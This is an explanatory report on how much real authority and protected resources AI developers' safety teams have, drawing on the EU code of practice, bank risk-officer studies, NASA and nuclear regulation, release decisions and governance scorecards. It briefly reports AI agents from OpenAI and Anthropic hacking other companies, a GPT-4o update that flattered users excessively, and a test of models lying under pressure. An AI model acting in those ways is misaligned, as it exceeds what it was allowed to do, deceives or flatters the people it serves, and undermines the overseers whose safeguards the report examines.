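Measure 8.2 covers staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Access is a useful addition that neither Anthropic's clause nor Meta's mentions. Even with thousands of chips, a safety team can't do much if the research department won't let it see how the company trained the model.

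But Measure 8.2 is weak protection for a safety team. The resources must be "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The company's "management bodies" must oversee the allocation, but the code defines that term to include executive as well as supervisory management. The executives who want the chips for something else could therefore be the ones overseeing the allocation.

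Measure 8.2 also applies to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1, including the heads of research and product who own the risks. A company might move fifty safety engineers from an independent risk officer to the head of product and argue that its total safety staff hadn't changed. It would still have to leave the risk officer with appropriate resources, but the code sets no minimum.

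### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains both measures. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta aren't on the list. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the company wouldn't sign because the code contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Even so, Meta promises its Director of Alignment and Risk three of the four resources in Measure 8.2.

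*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that companies can show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code. Signing makes compliance easier to show. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

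Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the Act doesn't set a safety budget. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four duties behind the safety chapter: to evaluate models, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep models secure.

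A signatory that gave its safety team too few resources would probably find it harder to use the code as proof of compliance. To fine it, the Commission would presumably have to link the shortage to a failure in one of those four duties, such as tests that nobody had time to run. Officials can ask signatories for records of their key decisions on risk, but these may not include a decision to take chips away from the safety team.

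The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, covered a report that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Constantin also found that lawyers disagreed over whether the EU AI Act applied to the case.

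The next table compares all four promises with the requirements for a protected budget.

| Promise | Amount | Base | Holder | Rule on reallocation | Report on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Computing power "secured to date", with no yearly schedule | Unclear: a research problem shared by several teams | None | None |
| Anthropic | None | None | Unclear: the RSO oversees allocation | None | None specific to resources |
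| Meta | None | None | Director of Alignment and Risk | None | Partial: resources used in safety tests |
| EU code, Measure 8.2 | None | None | Everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1 | None | Possibly, through records that officials can request |

### Why a company might refuse a fixed share

A company can have good reasons not to promise a percentage. Nobody knows the right figure, and it may change quickly. Studying a small model's internal workings may take a few dozen chips, while testing a large model as an agent on many long tasks may take thousands of chips. A team of 25 might have had trouble using a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity well, even though it clearly wanted more than it got.

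An early version of Anthropic's policy set aside 1% of computing power for a narrower purpose, elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort a real attacker would make because, it explained, specific methods can go out of date. It also dropped a fixed three-month testing schedule because the schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A fixed budget share could cause similar problems if researchers ran wasteful experiments at the end of the year to use it up.

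A percentage also encourages creative accounting. Filters that check every customer's request use computing power, and a company could meet a 10% target largely by counting them. If safety work is part of ordinary model training, as Altman and Brockman's "harmony of safety and capabilities" seems to imply, even honest accountants might disagree about what to count. And if a company publishes both the percentage and the number of chips in its safety budget, competitors can calculate how many chips it has in total.

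These are reasonable objections to a permanent public percentage, but most of them don't apply to protecting whatever amount the company chooses. OpenAI's executives already set computing budgets every quarter. They could have added a rule that nobody could cut the safety team's allocation before the next quarter without the team's consent or a board committee's approval. An exception for emergencies would be sensible, provided the company later returned the chips. The safety team would still have to argue for its budget every quarter, but it could finish an experiment it had started.

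### What a rater could grade instead

Raters could ask who can reduce the safety team's allocation between budget meetings and whose consent that requires. A company could answer both questions without revealing secret figures. SaferAI's criterion for an executive risk officer requires only sufficient resources, so a company can satisfy it without answering either question.

A company could also publish the percentage of the planned allocation that the team received. If the plan was 1,000 chips for a quarter and the team got 600, the company would report 60%, without disclosing how many chips it has in total. A company could score 100% by planning for ten chips and delivering all ten, so a rater would also want to know who set the plan and whether the head of safety had agreed to it.

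Raters may learn the most from counting refused requests. A company could send its board committee a list of the safety team's refused requests for staff or computing power, with the reasons, and tell raters how many there were. Some refusals would be sensible, since every team asks for more than it needs. But such a list would have shown within a few quarters that the Superalignment team wasn't getting the computing power OpenAI had promised, even while OpenAI could still argue that it had until 2027 to deliver it.

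## Does formal authority change what companies decide?

Banks whose risk officers had higher standing suffered smaller extreme losses in the years around the 2008 financial crisis. A later law forced some banks to set up a risk committee, but those banks did not become less risky. Formal authority therefore seems to help mainly in companies that already want it. The evidence on AI developers is limited to a handful of cases, in which executives made most of the decisions. In one case, nobody asked the safety board before a test on the public began.

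Banks have much the same conflict as AI developers and publish far more about it. A trader who accepts a small chance of a ruinous loss can earn a bonus in every year that the loss doesn't happen. The chief risk officer is supposed to stop such bets, much as a head of safety is supposed to stop a dangerous release. Banks' annual filings show who holds that job and often what it pays, and their share prices show how much value they lose on bad days.

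### Powerful risk officers and safer banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of risk managers' standing at 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. The index runs from 1994 to 2009 and combines six facts about each bank:

- whether it has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
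- whether that person is among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than average

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of the six measures that varies most from bank to bank, so the researchers didn't have to decide which matters most. The share of banks with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time.

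Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7%. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a fairly typical difference between banks, was associated with a 5.4% to 13.2% reduction in tail risk the following year. For an average bank, this would be a modest improvement, from 4.7% to about 4.1% to 4.4%.

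Higher scores on the index in 2005 and 2006 also predicted fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. But it isn't clear what the risk officers at high-scoring banks did differently. These banks seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, which would be the obvious explanation, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the very large holdings of the biggest banks.

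*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whether banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 were related to their risk officer's position and reporting line. Among 372 American banks, those with a risk officer on the executive board did no better than the rest. The researchers also recorded whom the officer reported to at 85 mostly larger banks. Banks whose officer reported to the board returned 24 to 33 percentage points more than comparable banks, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive returned 28 to 37 points less.

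The gap between those two groups is 52 to 70 points, depending on the version of the analysis, which is suspiciously large given that the average bank among the 85 lost 26%. Only seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two collapses could account for much of the gap. The direction of the result is plausible, and bank profits follow the same pattern, but the size of the effect is unreliable.

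In the same analysis, banks with a dedicated risk committee had lower returns, but returns rose with every additional meeting. Based on Aebi and colleagues' estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year for its bank to do as well as one with no such committee, while the average was about four.

Pay is another measure of standing. *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) studied subprime mortgages, which lenders often sold to investors. A lender that sells a loan straight away has little reason to check whether the borrower can repay it, and the study found that stronger risk departments partly corrected this. According to *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015), Keys and colleagues measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives, and fewer borrowers defaulted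 where this share was higher. However, Ellul and Yerramilli describe the measure at one point as the risk manager's share and at another as a gauge of the chief financial officer's power, so it may reflect something broader than authority over risk.

The evidence from banks outside the United States is more mixed. Ellul summarises a study by Lingel and Sheedy of 60 large banks in 17 countries between 2004 and 2010. Banks with stronger board oversight of risk tended to have lower risk the following year, but banks with better risk management did not perform any better during the financial crisis.

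### Cautious banks or powerful officers?

A cautious bank may avoid risky loans and also give its risk officer a senior post. If caution explains both, promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would achieve nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in what banks did after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The banks with the worst losses in that crisis had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen those functions more than other banks did, which suggests they learned little from the crisis.

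The bias could also run the other way. A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to manage them. Comparing such banks with banks that take less risk would make their officers look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with these problems by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference in culture. The 13.2% estimate comes from this comparison. But the comparison doesn't remove temporary differences. A new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year, and the sale would look like an effect of the promotion.

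Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for a reason why a bank's index might rise that was unrelated to its own appetite for risk. For each bank, they used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of a similar size. If a bank strengthened its risk function only because its peers did, any change in its later losses should be due to the stronger function. The result held. But banks of similar size may also be in similar businesses and change strategy together, and for the longer period the peers' behaviour predicted the bank's own index only moderately well. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk probably explain part of the relationship but can't explain all of it.

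Even if the index as a whole matters, the study doesn't show which part a rater should reward. When the researchers split the index into the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee, and compared each bank with itself over time, neither part was significantly related to tail risk. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better committees, and higher profits with better-paid officers.

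### When the law imposes a risk committee

A law that imposes the same structure on cautious and reckless banks gives a better test. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the crisis, required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found no fall in risk at banks that the law forced to add a risk committee. Risk was lower at banks that had chosen to have a committee before the law required one, especially if the committee had more expertise in risk. After interviewing people involved, the researchers also concluded that the committees actively monitor managers instead of just approving their proposals, although the tasks that regulators set them limit how much monitoring they can do.

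One reading is that a committee achieves little in a bank that doesn't want one. Stulz and colleagues argue that not every bank benefits from a committee, so the banks without one may have been right not to have one. A committee may also do good work without reducing measured risk, because a bank that trusts its controls can sensibly take more risk. All three readings give reason to doubt that creating a committee is enough to make a company safer.

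There is also evidence that appointing a chief risk officer can make matters worse. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) covers 157 of the largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, almost the same years as Ellul and Yerramilli's work. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new and untested derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on other assets.

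Dobbin and his co-authors offer two explanations. Risk officers had come to see their job as earning the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives helped them bring the bank up to its limits. Other managers may also have become less careful once somebody else was in charge of risk, as Pernell explained in a release from the American Sociological Association.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Pernell and her colleagues measured derivatives holdings rather than losses, and Ellul and Yerramilli found no sign that banks trading more derivatives had higher tail risk. Pernell and her colleagues also looked at whether a bank had appointed a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked mostly at how senior and well paid the officer was. A bank that gives an officer the title without the power might take more risk, because its managers become less careful and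 nobody stops them.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by announcing a new head of safety who ranks three levels below the chief executive. A safety team whose bonuses depend on getting models through review may come to see its job as finding the weakest safeguards that will pass.

A risk manager can hold a senior title without being able to control what a company does. Ellul recounts that David Andrukonis, the risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, warned senior managers about the dangers of subprime loans before the crisis but could not restrain them. JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when a flawed trading strategy at its London office cost it $6 billion in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). A single loss doesn't prove that the officer and the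 committee were useless, but it shows that a bank can have everything on a governance checklist and still miss a major problem.

None of these studies measured the risk officer's staff or budget, so they can't show whether a powerful officer with five staff does better than a weak one with two hundred. The nearest evidence is on which governance features banks choose to combine. Banks whose independent directors had more financial experience scored lower on Ellul and Yerramilli's index, as if one made up for the other, while banks with more independent boards scored higher. These choices don't show whether adding staff makes an officer's power more useful.

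### Spaceflight and nuclear power

Accident investigators and nuclear regulators have taken clearer positions on resources. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had damaged the wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers didn't obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its money and couldn't do its own detailed analyses. The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control the technical requirements and every waiver from them. The new body would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

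This recommendation combines nearly everything the AI scorecards assess separately. The power to grant waivers is close to a veto, because a shuttle that doesn't meet a requirement can't fly without a waiver. Headquarters funding protects the budget from the programme's managers. The power to define an anomaly stops those managers from avoiding review by calling a problem routine. At an AI company, the equivalent would be letting the safety team decide whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

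The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality assurance rules for nuclear plants, in Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations, have a similar aim. People who check quality must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions were carried out. They must report to managers senior enough to give them sufficient independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The rules also require plants to consider what equipment and skills the checks need, and to train the staff. Unlike the Columbia board, the rules don't call for a separate budget, but the regulator can enforce them by fining a plant or shutting it down.

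Neither the recommendation nor the rule is a test of whether such authority works, although the investigators and regulators were experienced and the Columbia board had studied one failure in great detail. The record of later shuttle flights can't settle the question either. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 missions and none in the last 22, but even at the old accident rate, the chance of completing 22 flights without a loss was about two-thirds. NASA also changed much else after the accident, including the foam.

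### Do ratings of corporate governance predict anything?

Before AI scorecards existed, commercial firms were already selling investors ratings of how well companies are governed, based on things like the independence of directors. In *Rating the Ratings* (2010), Robert Daines, Ian Gow and David Larcker tested whether several of these ratings predicted later outcomes, including corrections to company accounts, shareholder lawsuits, profits and share returns. The ratings predicted these much less well than the firms claimed. The best performer, which relied heavily on accounting data, had modest predictive power. Different firms' ratings of the same company also showed little correlation.

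An academic index initially looked more promising. In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick counted 24 provisions that protect a company's managers from takeover. During the 1990s, shares in the companies with the fewest provisions beat those with the most by about 8.5% a year, after adjusting for risk. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Charles Wang later found that this advantage disappeared in 2000 to 2008, probably because investors had learned to pay more for well-governed companies. Aebi and colleagues found no relationship between the same index and bank returns during the crisis.

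For banks, a good rating could even indicate worse performance. Aebi and colleagues report a finding by Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz that banks whose boards were friendlier to shareholders, according to one of the commercial ratings, did worse in the crisis. Their explanation is that these boards pushed managers to earn more for shareholders, and the managers responded by taking risks that seemed worthwhile at the time.

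A board can be independent of management and still want what investors want. A rater who gives AI companies credit for independent directors should therefore ask what those directors are supposed to protect. OpenAI's agreement with California bars directors from weighing stockholders' financial interests on safety issues, which addresses this problem more directly than a high proportion of outside directors would.

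Ellul and Yerramilli's index predicted losses better than most of the commercial ratings predicted any outcome, perhaps because it was narrower. It used six facts about one function, and Ellul and Yerramilli had a clear idea of which losses that function should prevent. They also had an advantage over the rating firms because they chose the six facts after the crisis. Nobody has yet tested how well an AI scorecard predicts outcomes.

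### Who made the decision at AI developers

The clearest example of an AI company bypassing a review took place in India in 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new models before release. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused Microsoft of testing the then-unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though it later gave approval.

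Microsoft's test went ahead without anyone asking the Deployment Safety Board for approval, so the board was bypassed rather than overruled. Its power to approve releases had no effect on people who could give users access to the model without its permission. The test was small, which may be why somebody thought it didn't need approval. A company can prevent this by defining a release to include limited trials with real users, and by technically blocking access to a new model until the safety body has approved it.

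A review can also happen on schedule but have little chance of changing the decision. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024), in the Washington Post, reports that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The power that mattered here was control over the launch date, and a safety team that could delay the launch until it finished testing would have been in a much better position, even without a veto.

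In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the model. The update flattered users excessively and could reinforce their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when evaluations and user trials look good.

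The testers could only advise, but a head of safety with a veto might well have approved the update too. The testers had only an impression to go on, and a company that stopped every launch because some testers felt uneasy would rarely launch anything. They lacked a measurement of flattery, which OpenAI's launch tests didn't include at the time. This somewhat supports the view that authority and resources are complements.

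OpenAI has also delayed releases for safety reasons. On 11 July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would postpone a model whose weights anyone could download, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Such a model is practically impossible to withdraw once people have copies. OpenAI released it on 5 August, after its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed an attempt to retrain the model for dangerous uses and concluded that it remained below the High level. OpenAI hasn't shown that the group asked for the delay. Companies may also cite safety for delays they wanted for other reasons.

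The best evidence that a safety body has delayed a release is still Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice formally requested a delay. This is the only one of these cases in which someone outside management is on record as having used formal authority over safety.

In the most recent case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

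The delay was an expensive decision in favour of caution, made by the executive with the most to lose commercially, but it is weak evidence about the authority of Anthropic's safety staff. The Responsible Scaling Officer may have demanded the delay, threatened to withhold an approval, or simply agreed with it. A company whose chief executive decides to wait may behave very differently under another chief executive, or under the same one when business is worse.

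| Case | Who made the decision | What the safety function did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | The Deployment Safety Board had no chance to review it first |
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | OpenAI's leaders, who set the date | Tested in about a week |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | Some testers raised concerns but could only advise |
| Downloadable model, July 2025 | OpenAI, through its chief executive | The Safety Advisory Group reviewed tests; its part in the delay is unknown |
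| Two delays of unnamed models | OpenAI, at its board committee's request | The Safety and Security Committee formally asked for both |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic, through its chief executive | Unknown |

These six cases aren't a fair sample, because journalists and former employees have a reason to publicise failed reviews, and companies have a reason to publicise delays. The public is unlikely to hear about it when a head of safety objects and the product team agrees to wait two weeks. If safety authority works, it may work mostly through agreements like this.

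### From banks to AI developers

Ellul and Yerramilli needed 72 banks and 16 years of share prices to detect a reduction of 5% to 13% in losses on bad days. Only five companies in the AI Safety Index have published safety frameworks, and those frameworks are only a few years old. There is also no agreed measure of harm for these companies comparable to a fall in a bank's share price. If a stronger safety function made an AI developer 10% less likely to cause a serious accident, no study of these five companies could detect the effect.

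A veto is hard to study because an effective one may never be used. Suppose the head of safety at Alder, the hypothetical developer with a binding veto, has refused nothing in three years. Product managers may have learned to submit only models with good safeguards, or the head of safety may approve everything. To tell which, a rater would need to see what managers changed before each review.

Differences between the industries suggest that authority would achieve less at an AI developer than the bank results imply. A risk officer can tell a trader that a position exceeds its limit by $40 million, but a head of safety often has to argue about whether a test result means anything. Bank supervisors also expect banks to have a working risk function and can punish those that don't. Shareholders lose their money when a bank collapses, so they have some reason to want a strong risk officer, but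 much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

However, a veto at the moment of release could matter more at an AI company than any comparable power at a bank, provided the person holding it knows what the model can do. A developer cannot take back model weights once it has released them, whereas a bank can often sell a bad position, at a loss, and its risk officer can object again the next day.

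The Dodd-Frank result probably applies best to AI developers, because it depends less on the details of banking. A company that creates a committee because it wants one is likely to appoint good members and listen to them, whereas a company that creates one to satisfy somebody else can meet the requirement without doing either. Scorecards create a mild version of the same pressure. Once developers know that a board committee earns a higher mark, having one is weaker evidence that they care about its advice. The same problem applies from the start to the committees under the White House accord, since companies are setting them up to meet commitments they made to the government.

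## How can an outsider tell whether the authority is real?

An outsider can usually find out what a company has written about its safety staff's authority, but rarely whether anybody has used it. Both scorecards depend mainly on companies' own documents, and neither uses an independent audit of who can stop a release. New state laws, the European Union's enforcement powers and the White House accord could produce better evidence, though much of it will go to officials and boards instead of the public.

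### From a job title to an audit

The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| A named role | Nobody has the job | The person has no power |
| A written power | The role is only a title | Executives can set the power aside without breaking a rule |
| A written limit on override | The rules let executives overrule a refusal | People ignore the rules, or the safety officer never dares to refuse |
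| A record of use | The power exists only on paper | The company left out the cases that look bad |
| Confirmation by an independent auditor | The company invented or selected the record | The auditor checked too little, or practice has changed since |

Alder, the hypothetical developer with a binding veto, could start to convince a sceptic by naming its head of safety, so the sceptic knows whom to ask. It could also publish the rule that every release needs that person's signature, and that the chief executive can't sign instead, to show how the veto should work. It could then disclose that the head of safety refused two of last year's nine releases, and what happened next. An auditor would read all nine files, interview the head of safety in private, and check that no other model had reached customers without a signature.

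Companies don't produce this evidence in a set order. Google DeepMind's written rules require a "governance function" to approve releases, but the company doesn't identify who that is. Anthropic has a named officer with written power to approve releases, but no written limit on overriding that officer. OpenAI's board committee has a record of using its authority, since its chair testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. Testimony is better evidence than a press release because lying in court is a crime.

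An outsider can learn more from a safety team's refusals than from its approvals. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had judged GPT-5-Thinking to have High capability, which meant the model needed stronger safeguards before release. This shows that the group met and reached an inconvenient conclusion, but not what would have happened if the executives had disagreed.

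### What the raters can see

SaferAI scores only companies' published safety frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, also considered model cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues explain that it stopped using these because they may describe something a company did only once, and because companies that publish a lot would have an advantage. The change made the comparison fairer, but it also excluded most records of safety teams using their authority. A company can therefore earn marks for describing a role, a power or a limit on override, but not for having put any of them into practice.

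As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, even those marks show only that a company has documented a process, not that the process is good or that anyone follows it. A company could define danger thresholds, for example, but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release, and an advisory committee could earn a high mark even if all its members worked for the head of product. People might also reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. The researchers write that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company follows its own document.

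The Future of Life Institute also uses a company survey and press reports. The survey can uncover things a framework leaves out, such as Google DeepMind's internal whistleblowing policy. But companies write their own answers, and the institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

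Press reports partly make up for this, because a company can't choose what its former employees tell a journalist. But coverage is uneven, so a company whose staff never talk to reporters may look better than one whose staff do, even if its safety team has less power.

### How "may" leaves a power undefined

Outsiders can check a safety team's power only if the company says who holds it, when they must use it and what happens then. A company could write, for example, "The head of safety will stop the release if the model fails this test." The statement "We may consider delaying a release where appropriate" leaves out all three details. It also gives no one a new power, since any company may delay its own product, and it contains no promise that the company could break.

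xAI's emergency procedures show how much one word can change. In a February 2025 draft of its framework, xAI (2025) wrote that if it learned of an imminent threat, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. It also wrote that it "would temporarily fully shut down" a system that unjustifiably raised the likelihood of a catastrophe. In the August version, xAI (2025) changed "would" to "may" in both places, and made notifying the police depend on its own judgment that this was warranted. SaferAI's mark for xAI's escalation procedures fell from 75% to 50%.

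Google DeepMind made a similar change to its commitment on safety cases, which are arguments that a model's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues quote an earlier version, under which a safety case "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. Under the later version, it "may be updated if deemed necessary", with no indication of who decides.

Companies can reasonably defend flexible wording on the grounds that nobody can foresee every emergency. Stelling and colleagues accept that it may suit a company that uses its framework mainly to learn, and they cite an argument that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. But a company can leave room for judgment about what to do and still specify who decides, for example by writing "The head of safety decides whether to shut down the system."

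### xAI as a test case

In the SaferAI scores that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, xAI received 23% for risk governance, ahead of Google DeepMind with 16% and Meta with 15%. A year later, the institute's reviewers found that xAI had no defined decision-maker for releases, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI's lead suggests that a higher governance score does not reliably indicate more safety authority.

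Little of xAI's score came from authority over releases. It received 10% for its go/no-go protocol and nothing for an executive risk officer or a board committee. Its best marks were 75% each for naming risk owners, having escalation procedures, and a culture in which staff can speak up. Under SaferAI's weights, risk owners and escalation each contributed 4.7 of xAI's 23 points. If xAI had scored zero for risk owners, as Google DeepMind did, it would still have been ahead with 18%, but if it had scored zero for escalation too, it would have had 14% and come last of the three.

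The 75% score for risk owners was generous. In the draft current in July 2025, xAI wrote only that it "intend[ed] to designate" them, for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber risks and loss of control. It named nobody and gave the future owners no power over releases. A plan to create a role is weaker evidence than a named role, which is the weakest kind of evidence in the table.

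The draft probably didn't cover the model that xAI released that month. The company expected to apply the draft to future models "not currently in development", and xAI (2025) later disclosed that Grok 4 had begun training around September 2024. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyber capability. But xAI had given those limits only as examples, so it could argue that it had broken no commitment.

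The two verdicts on xAI are a year apart and come from different raters, who read different documents. SaferAI's own later assessment, based on the August 2025 framework, allows a comparison by the same rater. In it, Stelling and colleagues cut xAI's mark for risk owners to 25% and its governance score to 16%, although one passage in their paper gives 19%. xAI still scored higher than Google DeepMind, which had fallen to 11%, and Meta, which still had 15%, so the earlier generous mark was not the only reason for its lead.

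Using the Future of Life Institute's own grades from July 2025 removes the difference in dates. Its reviewers gave xAI a D+ for Safety Frameworks, the same as Google DeepMind and Meta, so they didn't share SaferAI's view that xAI was ahead, although their grade covered more than governance. xAI received another D+ in the December 2025 edition and a D in July 2026. It fell behind mostly because the other two improved: by July 2026 Google DeepMind had a C and Meta a C-, after both had published new frameworks.

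The 2026 reviewers also had incomplete evidence. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the survey, so "no evidence" of a meaningful safety team doesn't prove it had none. The grading sheet on risk governance used xAI's August 2025 framework, although the company had published a newer one before the institute's deadline.

| Version | Risk owners | Shutting down a dangerous system | Who decides on a release |
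|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 draft | xAI intends to designate them, with three example areas | "Would" | Nobody named |
| August 2025 | xAI designates them, with no areas given | "May" | Nobody named |
| December 2025 | They also audit whether the company follows the framework | "May" | Nobody named, but reviews before release include test results |
| June 2026 | They appear only under incident reporting | "May" | Nobody named |

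The December version would probably not have changed the reviewers' minds. It adds audits but assigns them to the risk owners, who would be checking their own work. In the latest version, xAI (2026) makes one firmer promise, to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. However, xAI doesn't identify who decides this, and the latest version no longer includes numerical limits such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

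Another rater, AI Lab Watch, judged the August text much more harshly than SaferAI did. Its *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* concluded that the framework would reduce very little risk. It objected in particular to xAI's only limit for loss of control, which required a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure, because it considered that test almost irrelevant to a catastrophic loss of control.

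One company's example isn't enough to show whether SaferAI's governance scores are valid, and 23% was a poor score anyway. But the example is a good reason to ignore differences of a few points between low-scoring companies, and to look at the scores for go/no-go decisions and oversight before the total.

### What new rules could reveal

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it could reveal about authority | Status |
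|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | How a company reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model, and its internal governance practices | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus an annual independent audit of compliance | Among the state laws that the institute described in July 2026 as in force or set to take effect |
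| EU AI Act and code of practice | Records of a company's main risk decisions, which officials can request | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026; signing the code is voluntary |
| White House accord | Whether each company has an internal safety team and an outside auditor | Voluntary; both due by 31 December 2026 |

The three state laws require companies to describe their governance, but a description can contain almost no information. In June 2026, xAI's governance section was two sentences long. xAI wrote there that it has governance structures "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws". California requires companies to describe their governance practices, and this phrase only refers back to the legal requirements without describing any practices.

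The rules on changes may be more useful. Under all three laws, a company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. If such a rule had applied in August 2025, xAI would have had to explain why it changed "would" to "may", if the change counted as material. Its June 2026 framework does not list changes or give reasons for them, though xAI may have published them elsewhere.

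California's fines could make frameworks vaguer. A company that promises its head of safety a binding veto risks a fine if the chief executive ignores it, and can avoid that risk by not making the promise. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A careful lawyer might therefore advise against writing down any limit on overriding the head of safety.

An audit could go further than a disclosure, depending on what the auditor checks. Stelling and colleagues distinguish audits of whether a company followed its procedures, whether its safeguards work, and whether it assessed the risks correctly. An audit of procedures is the least ambitious and can't show that a model is safe, but it is well suited to checking authority because the auditor only needs to compare the date of the safety officer's approval with the date users first got access. Even Anthropic's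 outside procedural review could establish whether its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approved each release in advance.

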